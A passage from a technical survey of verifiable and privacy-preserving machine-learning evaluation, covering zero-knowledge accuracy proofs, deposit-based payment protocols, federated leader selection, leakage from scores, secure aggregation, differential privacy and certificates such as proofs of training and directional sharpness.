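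The seller would otherwise have to prove a run of the model on every test case, so Zhou and colleagues propose random sampling to make the zk-SNARK version more efficient. In a simple form of sampling, soundness is weaker against small exaggerations of accuracy than against large ones. Suppose the seller runs the model on 10,000 cases, commits to all the answers, and then proves that a random 100 of them are the model's real outputs, which takes a hundredth of the work of proving them all. If the model is really 85% accurate, the seller has to falsify 1,000 answers to reach 95%, and the chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is about 1 in 40,000. But if the model is 94% accurate, the seller needs only 100 false answers, and the checks would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

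Cheating gets easier if the seller draws the sample itself by hashing its commitment, as the Fiat–Shamir transform would suggest. A seller with an 85% model could change the random string in the commitment and try again in private, and after about 40,000 tries it would probably have a sample that misses every false answer. Cryptographers often aim for a cheating probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. Reaching that takes about 800 checks against the ten-point lie and about 5,900 against the one-point lie, so sampling still saves a lot of work only in the first case. It's better for the buyer to choose the sample after the seller has committed. *VeriML* (2019) makes a similar trade for training, proving randomly selected iterations to show a client that a paid service did the work it charged for.

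*Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* describes an attack on contingent payment that lets a buyer learn part of the goods without paying. The buyer ran the proof system's setup, because a seller who ran it could forge proofs. But a dishonest buyer could plant values in the setup that made the seller's proof leak information. *ZKCPlus* uses a proof system that avoids this setup. For a three-layer convolutional network with 8,620 weights, proving and checking one prediction took less than a second, and delivering the weights took about another second.

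Campanelli and colleagues also treat paying for a service as a separate problem from buying goods. An accuracy test illustrates why, since a customer who only wants to know whether a model passes learns that from the proof and then has no reason to pay.

### Deposits on both sides

In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Daniel Kang and colleagues use deposits to handle that problem. Their protocol works for buyers of either the model itself or its predictions. Let N be the number of test cases, E the cost of collecting and labelling one case, Z the cost of proving one prediction, and P the cost of running the model once without a proof.

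1. The seller commits to the model, and the buyer commits to the test set.
2. Each side deposits 2NE, plus a small fee.
3. The buyer sends the test set to the seller, who can run the model and withdraw. If the seller withdraws, it receives NP from the buyer's deposit for its trouble.
4. Otherwise the seller sends the buyer the model's outputs, with proofs.
5. If the model meets the accuracy target, the buyer pays 2NZ. If it doesn't, the seller loses its deposit to the buyer.

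With 600 cases that cost $1 each to collect, both sides deposit $1,200. Proving costs about $0.17 per case, so a seller whose model passes spends about $100 on proofs and receives about $200. A seller that sends proofs for a failing model loses $1,200. A rational seller whose model fails will therefore withdraw, so the buyer will usually see either a pass or a withdrawal. Because the buyer receives the outputs, it also learns the exact accuracy of any model that passes.

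The seller commits before it sees any of the data, which is why Luck and colleagues rate the design as resilient to vendors that build a model around the test set.

A fuller version of the protocol protects both sides better. A dishonest buyer might send a test set with wrong labels to collect the seller's deposit, so the seller first picks N₁ random cases and inspects them before deciding whether to continue. If the seller withdraws after the buyer has sent the rest, it loses its whole deposit. Each seller must also put up a standing stake of 1,000 × N₁ × E, which makes it expensive for one cheat to pose as many sellers. With 100 preview cases at $1 each, the stake is $100,000, so the scheme makes sense only for a model that earns more than that.

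Kang and colleagues' analysis omits part of the buyer's loss in an abandoned test. It counts only N₁P, the seller's compensation, which is at most a few cents for 100 images. But the buyer has also given away 100 labelled cases that cost $100 to collect and that it can't safely use with this seller again. If the test data are rare medical images, that loss could be far larger than the compensation.

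How many cases does the buyer need? Kang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the accuracy measured on N random cases exceeds the model's accuracy on new cases by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). (The paper prints the formula with N in the wrong place, but its sample sizes are right.) For a 5% chance of error, they estimated these costs:

| Margin ε | Test cases | Cost of proving and checking |
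|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 600 | $99.93 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2,396 | $399.08 |
| 1 percentage point | 14,979 | $2,494.90 |

Those costs are for a small version of MobileNet v2, an image classifier. Its top five guesses include the right answer for 59% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A version that reaches 79% took 15 times as long to prove. If the cost rises in proportion, achieving the one-point margin would cost about $38,000.

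Proving one prediction with the small version took 163 seconds when the circuit didn't hash the weights. Kang and colleagues say that hashing them takes about as much work as running the model inside the proof, so a proof tied to a committed model should take roughly twice as long. They estimate that pvCNN would need at least 31,011 seconds for a comparable prediction, but they scaled up published timings rather than running pvCNN themselves.

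### Using the same data again

| Design | Who sees the test data | When | Can the buyer or tester use them again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, as in Kurtulmus and Daniel | Everyone | After submissions close | No |
| Contingent payment with an ordinary zk-SNARK | The seller | Before it makes the proof | Not safely with this seller |
| Deposits, as in Kang and colleagues | The seller | After both sides commit | Not safely with this seller |
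| Encrypted test, as in Weng and colleagues | Nobody directly, but the server sees intermediate values | During the test | Yes, if the server can't reconstruct them |

A seller that has seen the data can train its next model on them or pass them to a competitor. A buyer can still compare ten sellers with one test set if all ten commit to their models before any of them receives it. This happens automatically under the 2018 contract, because submissions close before the buyer publishes the test data. But if a seller comes back next year with an improved model, the buyer needs a new test set.

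Encrypted images can stay useful for longer, and the same ones could serve many vendors. But they become less useful with each test, because the vendor learns which images the model got wrong. A vendor that submitted a hundred versions and advertised the best could end up fitting its model to the test set without ever seeing an image. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing a test set once the model's owner has learned a substantial part of it. A threshold proof would slow that learning, because the vendor would get only a pass or fail for each version instead of a list of right and wrong answers.

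## A federated network that publishes each score with a proof

Some federated networks make clients compete on accuracy, and their claims then need checking. Fu and colleagues designed ZKPoT (Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training) for networks that use a blockchain instead of a central server. In each round, the client with the most accurate model becomes the leader, which averages the clients' models into the next global model. In earlier schemes of this kind, clients ran one another's models to check the claimed accuracy. That exposed the weights and, through them, information about the training data. ZKPoT replaces the check with a proof:

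1. Each selected client trains the global model on its own data, quantises the result and sends a commitment to the task publisher, the organisation that started the project.
2. The publisher sends back the test set with the correct labels.
3. The client measures its model's accuracy and makes a Groth16 proof that the committed model got that many answers right.
4. The client posts the accuracy, the proof, the commitment and the storage address of its model.
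5. The network sorts these entries by accuracy and checks proofs from the top. The first client whose proof gets the votes of two-thirds of the network becomes the leader.
6. The leader checks the remaining proofs, drops models below a required accuracy and averages the rest.

*FedChain* (Wang, 2023) had earlier proposed zkCNN for a similar purpose. In that design, the verifiers supply the test samples and see every prediction, so they learn more than the total.

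### What the experiments measured

Fu and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 200 rounds. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they trained networks that protect the local models by adding random noise during training. On CIFAR-10, ZKPoT's global model stayed above 50% accuracy. The network with the least noise was nearly as accurate but fluctuated more, and those with more noise did worse. ZKPoT was also the most accurate on MNIST. The proofs leave training unchanged, so these results mainly measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

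The privacy tests included a malicious client that tried to identify which records another client had trained on and to reconstruct them. Adding noise made both attacks less successful. Against ZKPoT, the first attack did little better than guessing and the second had no information to use, because the experiment assumed that the attacker couldn't see the weights.

In another test, a third of the clients reported false accuracy scores in order to become leader and replace the global model with random numbers. The proofs exposed the false scores, and the global model's accuracy didn't drop. But a malicious client that really did train the best model would still become leader, and ZKPoT includes no proof that the leader averages the models correctly.

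On a laptop, proving took 195 seconds per round for CIFAR-10 and 168 for MNIST, and the network took about 5 seconds to check the proof. The paper doesn't state how many test images each proof covers. Covering all 10,000 MNIST images would require a billion multiplications, far too many for a laptop to prove with plain Groth16 in three minutes, so the proofs probably cover a small sample. With 100 images, sampling error would be around five percentage points at 50% accuracy, which could easily change who becomes leader.

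### Who can read the models

The clients store their models on IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address is a hash of its contents. Anyone who has the address can normally download the file. ZKPoT clients post these addresses where the whole network can read them, and the paper describes no encryption or access control. If the files are unencrypted, any client could download a rival's model and attack it, which would break the assumption behind the privacy tests. Any client could also run the model on the test set, which would make the proof unnecessary.

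The clients could instead post only their scores and proofs, and send their models to the leader once the network has chosen one. The leader would then have to check that each model matches its commitment. That requires the random number used to make the commitment, which the clients don't post. Without this check, a client could prove the accuracy of a good model and send a harmful one.

The publisher is another weak point, because it runs the Groth16 setup alone. If it kept the secret numbers from the setup, it could enter the contest, forge a proof of perfect accuracy, become leader and read every model. Fu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the publisher follows the protocol, though it may be curious about the models. A setup ceremony that included some of the clients would make this assumption unnecessary.

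The commitment also gives less protection against training on the test data after the first round. The publisher withholds the test set until a client has committed, but the paper doesn't describe a new test set for each round. Everyone who checks a proof needs the test data, so clients could train on it before committing from the second round onward.

### Ranking and admission

Suppose three clients have models with accuracies of 62%, 58% and 41%, and the leader admits only models that reach 50%.

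| What the clients send | What the network sees | Can it choose the best? | Can it apply the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Whatever each client claims, perhaps 99% from the worst | Only if it trusts the clients | Only if it trusts the clients |
| Proved scores | 62%, 58% and 41% | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold proofs | Two passes and one missing proof | No | Yes |

To choose the best model without seeing exact scores, the network would need a proof that 62 is greater than 58. Neither client can make that proof alone, because neither knows the other's score. They could use secure multi-party computation, or the network could raise the threshold one point at a time until only one client still passes. This would reveal each losing score to within a point, but only a lower bound on the winning score. If the clients had already committed to their scores and proved them correct, each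 step would require only short range proofs.

*DP-Hype* (2025) offers another way to pick a winner when a network is choosing between training settings. Each client tries the settings on its own data and votes for the ones that work best. The server sees only the total votes for each setting, with random noise added. This keeps the individual scores private, but nothing proves that the clients tested the settings before voting.

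A pass is enough for admission. The exact score has no use once the network has a leader, because the averaging step weights models by data, not accuracy.

In ZKPoT, the exact score reveals little about the model. A count of correct answers out of 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits of information, while the MNIST model has more than 100,000 weights. Revealing the score is riskier for the hospital in the earlier example, because the test records are private and the company chooses the model.

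### What a pass gives away

Zero knowledge hides the witness but not whether the statement is true. If the hospital sends a proof whenever it can, the company can infer from a missing proof that the loss is at or above the limit.

A company that is allowed to ask repeatedly can use these answers to narrow down the loss. Suppose it knows that the loss is between 0 and 2. It first sets a limit of 1, and the hospital, whose loss is 0.48, passes. The hospital also passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.25. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 2/2¹⁰, or just under 0.002. The company then knows that the loss is between 0.4785 and 0.4805, which is almost as much as it would learn from a published score.

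The search works because the company chooses each limit after seeing the previous answer. Ten evenly spaced limits fixed in advance would place the loss only within a band about 0.18 wide. The hospital can protect itself by agreeing to a limit before testing starts and refusing to answer more than a few queries on the same records. A nonce doesn't help because it makes each proof new without restricting how many the company can ask for.

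The hospital could also randomly withhold its proof even when it meets the limit. The company would then learn less from a missing proof, but it would undercount the hospitals that meet the limit.

### When one patient decides the result

A single pass-or-fail result can sometimes reveal a patient's diagnosis. In the five-patient example, the first four losses add up to 1.196. Suppose the company knows those four records and everything about the fifth patient except the diagnosis. The model gives the three possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the mean loss must be 0.378, 0.480 or 0.561. If the hospital's result is a fail at a limit of 0.5, the company knows the fifth patient has the third diagnosis.

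With a thousand patients, one record normally has little effect on the mean loss. But the company supplies the model and could design it to expose a particular person. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, healthy and ill, and the company knows one patient's test results. It designs a model that gives everyone else a 50% chance of each diagnosis, so each of the other 999 patients has a loss of 0.693 whatever their diagnosis. For the targeted patient, the model gives "ill" a probability of one in a million. If the patient is healthy, the mean loss is 0.692. If the patient is ill, their record adds 13.8 to the total and raises the mean to 0.706, so a limit of 0.7 separates the two cases.

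The company would learn the diagnosis even if the proof were perfectly sound and zero-knowledge. The hospital might notice that the model is useless for nearly everyone, but the attack can be made less obvious. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers developers who can ask a compliance team for a model's fairness score but can't see anyone's race or sex. The developers submit two ordinary models that give the same decisions for everyone except one person. They can then tell which group that person belongs to by whether the gap between the groups' approval rates rises or falls.

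### How much do scores leak?

Commey and colleagues based their warning about evaluation scores on two papers about attacks that use model parameters and updates, which contain far more information than a single loss. Other studies provide evidence on scores themselves, but the strongest results require an attacker with unusual control or knowledge.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) showed that one loss value can reveal every label in a test set if the attacker chooses the predictions and the arithmetic is precise enough. They pick predicted probabilities so that each possible set of labels produces a different loss. In a simplified version, a score rises by 1 if the first patient is ill, by 2 if the second is, and by 4 if the third is. A total of 5 can only mean that the first and third are ill.

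Ordinary computer arithmetic limits how many labels one score can reveal, because each label's contribution has to be double the last. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), by the same team, therefore also spreads the attack over many queries. Using one type of loss, the attack recovered every survival label in a dataset of 2,201 Titanic passengers. It took about 220 queries when the reported scores were off by at most 0.0001, and about 1,100 when they could be off by as much as 1. To use this attack on the hospital's data, the company would need to know enough about the patients for its model to give each one a different prediction.

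Other statistics can leak too. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) attacked a small set of counts from US census data, with fewer counts than people. The attacker knew everything about a target except one sensitive attribute, and had a similar dataset to learn from. It identified 14% of the cases it was looking for, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

These results are a good reason to restrict who can choose the model and how often they can request a score. They don't mean that one loss from an ordinary model, averaged over thousands of patients, will expose any of them.

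### Counting passes

A threshold proof may also reveal too little. Suppose 17 of 20 hospitals pass at a limit of 0.6, and no loss is above 2. The average loss across hospitals could be almost as low as 0.09, if the 17 have losses near zero and the other three are at 0.6, or almost as high as 0.81, if the 17 are just below 0.6 and the other three are at 2. More passes don't guarantee a lower average either. Twenty hospitals with a loss of 0.59 all pass, but their average is far worse than the 0.19 of a network with 17 hospitals at 0.1 and three at 0.7.

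Counts at several limits narrow the range of possible averages. Suppose 12 hospitals pass at 0.5, 17 at 1.0 and 19 at 1.5, and the twentieth is below 2. The average must then be between 0.3 and 0.8. But each extra limit reveals more about each hospital.

### Adding up hidden scores

If the company only wants the average, secure aggregation can provide it without revealing the individual losses. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its loss and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three hospitals have losses of 0.48, 0.70 and 0.35. The first and second agree on 3, the first and third on 7, and the second and third on 2.

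- The first sends 0.48 + 3 + 7 = 10.48.
- The second sends 0.70 − 3 + 2 = −0.30.
- The third sends 0.35 − 7 − 2 = −8.65.

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 1.53, so the average is 0.51. Real systems use very large random numbers and can still work when clients drop out.

The method doesn't prove that the scores are true. A hospital could enter a loss of 0.01, or even −5, and the company couldn't tell which hospital had lied. A proof could cover the masked value, but it would also have to cover the model run, with all the overhead described earlier.

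A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how to do this during training by sending different models to different clients. A similar attack would work during evaluation. The company could send one hospital the real model and give the others a model that always assigns 50% to each of two diagnoses. The other hospitals would each have a loss of 0.693, so the company could subtract their losses from the total to find the first hospital's loss. The hospitals can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received.

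*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) uses secure aggregation to show how many ill patients a model catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at every possible cut-off. Each client counts its ill and healthy patients in each narrow band of predicted risk, and the server adds up the counts. This takes about 32 KB per table of counts and at most four rounds of messages. When a disease is rare, these counts are much more useful than a pass result or an accuracy figure, because a model that calls everyone healthy can have high accuracy. Xu and Cormode assume that everyone follows the protocol, so their method does not stop a client from sending false counts.

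*FHAUC* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) uses homomorphic encryption instead. It calculates the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. With 100 participants, this took 0.68 seconds and was 99.93% accurate. One version protects against a server that tampers with the calculation, but it too relies on participants to report their results honestly.

### Adding noise

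Even an exact total can give someone away. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a study of medical data from several institutions, points out that secure aggregation hides each site's contribution but doesn't limit what the final result reveals about a donor. Differential privacy does set a limit, by adding random noise to the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, it requires that

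Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. With ε = 1, the result can change the odds of a guess about one patient by a factor of at most 2.7. A company that thought a patient had a 50% chance of being ill could become at most 73% sure.

The usual method adds noise proportional to the largest change one record can make to the score, divided by ε. One patient in 1,000 can change the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so with ε = 1 the noise is typically about that size. With 50 patients, it is typically about two percentage points. If the score is an average loss, the hospital must first cap each patient's loss. With a cap of 14 and 1,000 patients, the noise would typically be about 0.014, which is about as large as the difference that revealed the patient's diagnosis.

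Each answer weakens the hospital's privacy guarantee, so ten separate answers with ε = 1 each give an overall guarantee of ε = 10. For a single model and a fixed set of records, the hospital can avoid this by adding noise to the loss once and comparing that noisy figure with every limit. A company that tries ten limits would then learn only the noisy loss.

A threshold proof can cover a noisy loss, but it must also prevent the hospital from choosing noise that lowers the loss, such as −0.2. One solution is to generate the noise from two random numbers, one that the hospital commits to in advance and one that the company supplies afterwards. A pass would then mean that the noisy loss is below the limit, though the true loss could be slightly above it.

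Noise distorts scores more when it has to hide a whole client instead of one patient. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) used noisy accuracy scores to choose among 16 training settings. With 100 clients and ε = 1 for the whole search, their formula gives typical noise of 16 percentage points per score. When they sampled fewer than 1% of clients at this privacy level, the search did about as well on all four datasets as picking settings at random.

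Small test sets have the same problem. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports accurate results from a method that adds noise to the AUC calculation. Baykara and colleagues note that those experiments used 458,407 test records, and found that the method became unusable on much smaller test sets. They also found that the server could still infer each participant's own AUC. Combining noise with secure aggregation helps with both problems, because each client adds a small share of the noise and the server sees only the total. Xu and Cormode's curves stayed close to the true ones even with ε of 1 or less.

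### When a plain score is the better choice

A plain score is enough when the verifier can repeat the test. If a company has the model and the test data are public, rerunning the model is faster than checking a proof of the run and requires no trust. The same would apply to ZKPoT's leader, which receives the admitted models and has the test set.

Reporting the loss itself also makes faults easier to find. If a hospital reports only whether the model passes a limit of 0.6, the engineers won't learn that an update has raised the loss there from 0.48 to 0.58. A hospital that trusts the company with one average over thousands of patients could report the loss under a contract that allows audits. It should still refuse to score a long series of nearly identical models.

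Kuo and colleagues also tried choosing training settings on public data instead of the clients' private records, where exact scores could reveal information about the clients. When the public data resembled the clients' data, this worked about as well as testing on the clients' records without noise. When the two were badly mismatched, it could do worse than choosing at random.

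## Bounds proved from the training data alone

A developer may have no test set that an outsider would trust. Fresh medical records, for example, can take years to collect, and a developer that assembles its own test set can pick easy cases. But every developer has training data, and some proofs use only that data.

The most direct approach is a proof of training, which shows that the developer ran a stated algorithm on a committed dataset and obtained the committed model. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built Kaizen, a proof of training for neural networks, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) covers federated learning.

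A proof of training doesn't include a performance score, so it supports a claim about performance only if the verifier already believes that the algorithm produces a good model from the training data. In *ZKBoost*, soundness means that the prover knows some dataset that yields the model, and that dataset could have random labels.

These proofs are also slow. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each 16-image training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps and about 48 days to prove, and training usually takes many passes.

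The developer can also cheat while following the algorithm exactly. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, and the developer picks the seed that determines them. It could train a thousand models with different seeds, then prove the training of one that rejects a particular loan applicant. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They looked at confident predictions, where the reference model's probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. For 1.5% to 13.5% of these predictions, depending on the dataset, at least one of 1,000 seeds reversed the answer.

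### Close to the best possible model

Tan and colleagues ignore how the developer trained the model and prove that the result is close to the best one. Let L(w) be the training loss of a model with weights w, and let w* be the weights that make it as low as possible. The model is ε-vicinal if

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Usually nobody can calculate w* exactly, so the proof relies on the gradient ∇L(w), a list of the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. At the lowest point of a smooth loss, every slope is zero.

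Small slopes guarantee closeness only if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its surface is a single bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least some amount m. In that case,

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m

The value of m is hard to find, but developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to discourage extreme weights. With this penalty, m is at least λ for any convex loss, so the circuit only has to check that ‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ λε.

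Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two training records with values 2 and 4, and its loss is ½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 4)² + ½w², where the last term is the penalty with λ = 1. The slope of the loss is 3w − 6, so the best weight is 2. If the developer's model has w = 2.01, the slope is 0.03, which proves that the weight is within 0.03/λ = 0.03 of the best one, while the true distance is 0.01.

The same check limits how much training loss the developer has left on the table. Strong convexity means that

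L(w*) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·(w* − w) + (λ/2)‖w* − w‖²

Whatever w* is, the right-hand side can't be lower than L(w) − ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2λ). Rearranging gives

L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2λ) ≤ λε²/2

In the example, the bound is 0.00045 and the true excess is 0.00015. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.00005. This excess is in the total loss over all records, including the penalty, so the effect on the mean is even smaller.

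The bound is very tight, but it leaves L(w*) unknown. If the training labels were coin tosses, the best model would have a mean loss of about 0.69, and the developer could prove that its own model was almost exactly as good. Proving a low training loss would also require the circuit to calculate the loss and compare it with a limit. The circuit already calculates the predicted probability for every record, so the main addition would be the logarithms. The verifier should agree to the penalty strength λ beforehand, because a huge penalty makes closeness to the best model easy to prove while pulling every weight toward zero.

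### Which models qualify

Logistic regression meets the conditions. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, nearly meet them. Their loss has a corner where the slope is undefined, but the distance bound still holds with a suitable substitute for the slope. A more serious gap is that the paper proves strong convexity only in the weights, not in the intercept, a constant that the model adds to its weighted sum. A careful verifier would therefore require a penalty on the intercept too.

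Ordinary neural networks don't qualify. Their loss functions have many local minima, and a point with zero gradient may be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all. Adding a penalty of normal size doesn't make the loss convex.

For logistic regression, closeness to the best model also limits how far the developer can manipulate individual predictions. For a record x, the predicted probability can differ from the best model's by at most 0.25 × ‖x‖ × ε. With ε = 0.01, no confident prediction can flip unless ‖x‖ is above 20, and a typical record with 44 standardised features has ‖x‖ of about 6.6. When Tan and colleagues drew 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the best one, none changed a confident prediction on any of the five datasets.

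The seed attack probably relied on models that hadn't finished training. In a later test on one of the same datasets, 1,000 trained models all came within 0.00001 of the best one, and models that close couldn't disagree on a confident prediction. The attack still matters because a proof that the developer ran a fixed number of steps doesn't show that the model finished training.

### One gradient instead of a thousand passes

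Proving closeness requires one pass over the training data, however long training took. Tan and colleagues measured these costs for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Proved ε | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 30,162 | 44 | 0.0073 | 13 minutes | 4.3 GB |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 51 | 0.0084 | 23 minutes | 11.7 GB |
| Heart disease | 246,013 | 121 | 0.0081 | 4.9 hours | 106 GB |
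| Chess, smaller sample | 524,287 | 19 | 0.0077 | 1.7 hours | 139 GB |
| Chess, larger sample | 1,048,575 | 19 | 0.0080 | 3.4 hours | 203 GB |

A proof of all 1,000 training passes would need a circuit about 246 times as large as this one, which works on single bits. For circuits that add and multiply whole numbers, the estimated ratio is only about four. Tan and colleagues also estimate that an earlier proof of training, which uses a different proof system, would take 145 hours on data similar in size to the heart dataset, about 30 times as long as theirs.

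The amount of data exchanged is a bigger obstacle than the time the proof takes. It is interactive, so a regulator would have to stay online and exchange up to 203 GB, whereas a Groth16 proof is a few hundred bytes.

Almost all of the proved distance is a rounding margin. The circuit stores each value as a lower and an upper limit, and replaces the logistic curve with two approximations, one never too high and one never too low. On the Adult data, this margin adds between 0.0066 and 0.0082 to a distance that was below 0.00001.

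### Why a flat loss surface might be a good sign

Four of the six researchers turned to neural networks in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*. They aim to certify a sign that the generalisation gap is small. The gap is the difference between a model's expected loss on new cases and its loss on the training data.

Suppose two models each have a training loss of 0.01. Moving a weight by 0.1 raises the first model's loss to 0.02 and the second's to 1.01. The first sits in a flat valley of the loss surface and the second in a sharp one. New data change the surface slightly, as if the valley had shifted, which hardly affects the first model's loss but could raise the second's a lot. Simplicity is another reason to expect the first model to do better on new data. Weights in a flat valley need fewer digits of precision, so the model stores less detail about its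 training data.

Evidence for the link is mixed. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large comparison of possible indicators, found that measures based on sharpness did well. But sharpness can differ between networks that make identical predictions. In many ReLU networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the simplest sharpness measures without changing any prediction.

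Correcting for such rescaling doesn't settle whether flatter models do better on new data. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used measures designed to resist it and found that standard techniques for improving performance on new data often produced models that were sharper but did better. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another measure, also cites studies that found only a weak link between sharpness and performance in modern networks.

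A developer can also choose training settings that give a favourable value of the measure used in a certificate. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that such settings can easily change some indicators. Changing one optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm, which measures the size of the weights, from about 0.1 to over 100,000, while the test error barely changed. The path norm does not measure sharpness, but a verifier needs to check any indicator for this sensitivity before relying on it.

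### Directional sharpness

The new measure tests how steady a model's sharpness remains when someone keeps nudging the weights. It borrows the nudges from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat valleys. The calculation starts from the finished model:

1. A public random seed selects a small batch of B training records.
2. The sharpness s is the estimated rise in the batch's loss when the weights move a small distance ρ in the steepest direction. In the simplest version, s = ρ‖∇L(w)‖. The default version also multiplies each slope by the size of its weight, to counter the rescaling problem.
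3. The ratio r = s²/L compares the squared sharpness with the batch's loss.
4. A SAM step finds the slopes a short way uphill and uses them to adjust the weights.
5. After T rounds, the score is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the ratios.

Five rounds with ratios of 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.10 give a score of about 0.1, while ratios of 0.01, 0.5, 0.02, 3 and 0.1 give about 2.1. The developer proves that the score for the committed model and data is no higher than a public limit τ. The verifier should supply the seed after the developer has committed to the model and data, as with sampled test records.

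Small batches can reveal disagreements between records that cancel out in an overall average. If half of the records pull a weight up and the other half pull it down equally hard, the average slope is zero and the model looks flat. A batch of eight will often contain more records from one half, so its average slope will not be zero. Researchers have linked this kind of disagreement to faults such as memorised examples and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

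The case for using the score is mainly experimental, because the paper's theory supports it only indirectly. The paper proves that sharpness stays bounded near a stable minimum and that exponential growth in sharpness indicates an unstable one. Under the same assumptions, however, squared sharpness and loss rise together, so dividing one by the other removes much of that growth. The score also does not depend on the level of sharpness, since doubling every ratio leaves it unchanged.

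### How well the score tracks test performance

The main experiment used a grid of 1,152 image classifiers with different designs and training settings, all trained to a loss of about 0.01. It measured how closely each score's ranking of the models matched their ranking by the gap between test loss and training loss. With five rounds of eight records, the new score had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, unrelated to the limit above) of 0.71, against 0.58 for the best earlier sharpness measure. Ignoring ties, the new score put a random pair of models in the right order about 86% of the time, and the older one about 79%.

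Half of the grid used SAM or a closely related method for training, which could make a score based on SAM steps look better than it is. A version of the correlation that compares models differing in only one setting was still 0.68, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

In one comparison, the gap was 0.205 for a model trained with SAM and 0.273 for one trained without it. Directional sharpness was also lower for the SAM model, at 1.1 versus 5.7. The older sharpness measure was slightly higher for the SAM model, which fits the finding by Mason-Williams and colleagues that better models can be sharper. The new score may therefore work for reasons other than the wide-valley explanation.

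Other tests paired a sound model with a faulty one that looked equally accurate to the verifier:

| Fault | Sound model's score as a share of the faulty model's: directional sharpness | Same, older sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong training labels | 18% | 99% |
| Reliance on a coloured square that gives away the label | 8% | 96% |
| Backdoor from 1% poisoned images | 6% | 59% |
| Large loss of accuracy after 4-bit quantisation | 24% | 81% |
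| Unrepresentative test set of 100 images | 29% | 56% |

In practice, a verifier usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. It has to choose τ by scoring models of known quality on similar tasks, and a limit that works for one kind of network may not suit another. The experiments include a backdoor attack that uses SAM-style nudges to make the poisoned data more effective, but they don't test an attacker who trains a bad model specifically to get a low directional sharpness score.

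### What the certificate would cost

*Directional Sharpness* estimates that proving its certificate for VGG-11 would take 89 minutes, while proving full training would take 118,671 hours, or over 13 years. Both figures are extrapolations from Kaizen's published timings. Nearly all of the saving comes from proving fewer steps, since the certificate needs the equivalent of 10 ordinary training steps and full training needs 484,375.

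A proved test score is a fairer comparison. At the speed Qu and colleagues reported for the larger VGG16, a developer could prove about 420 test predictions in 89 minutes, though on different hardware. That is enough for a rough accuracy figure if a trustworthy test set exists.

In the paper's main use case, the verifier also receives the model, though the same kind of proof could keep the model hidden. A verifier that has the model needs the certificate only if it has no test cases of its own.

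### Whose training data?

Both schemes depend on the committed records being real. In the one-weight example, a developer who wants to pass off a weight of 5 as the best can commit to the values 7 and 8 instead of 2 and 4. The slope becomes 3 × 5 − 15 = 0, so the proof shows that 5 is the best possible weight. With directional sharpness, a developer could try a similar trick by relabelling every image with the model's own answer.

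*Directional Sharpness* assumes the data is authenticated and excludes forged datasets from its threat model. Device signatures, as in the federated case, could provide part of that authentication.

Authentic records can still contain mistakes, and the experiments with faulty models don't show whether directional sharpness would detect wrong labels that were already in the committed records. The researchers calculated the score on the clean training set, even when the model had learned from corrupted data. This setup represents a developer who commits to good data and secretly trains on an altered copy.

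### From training loss to a test score

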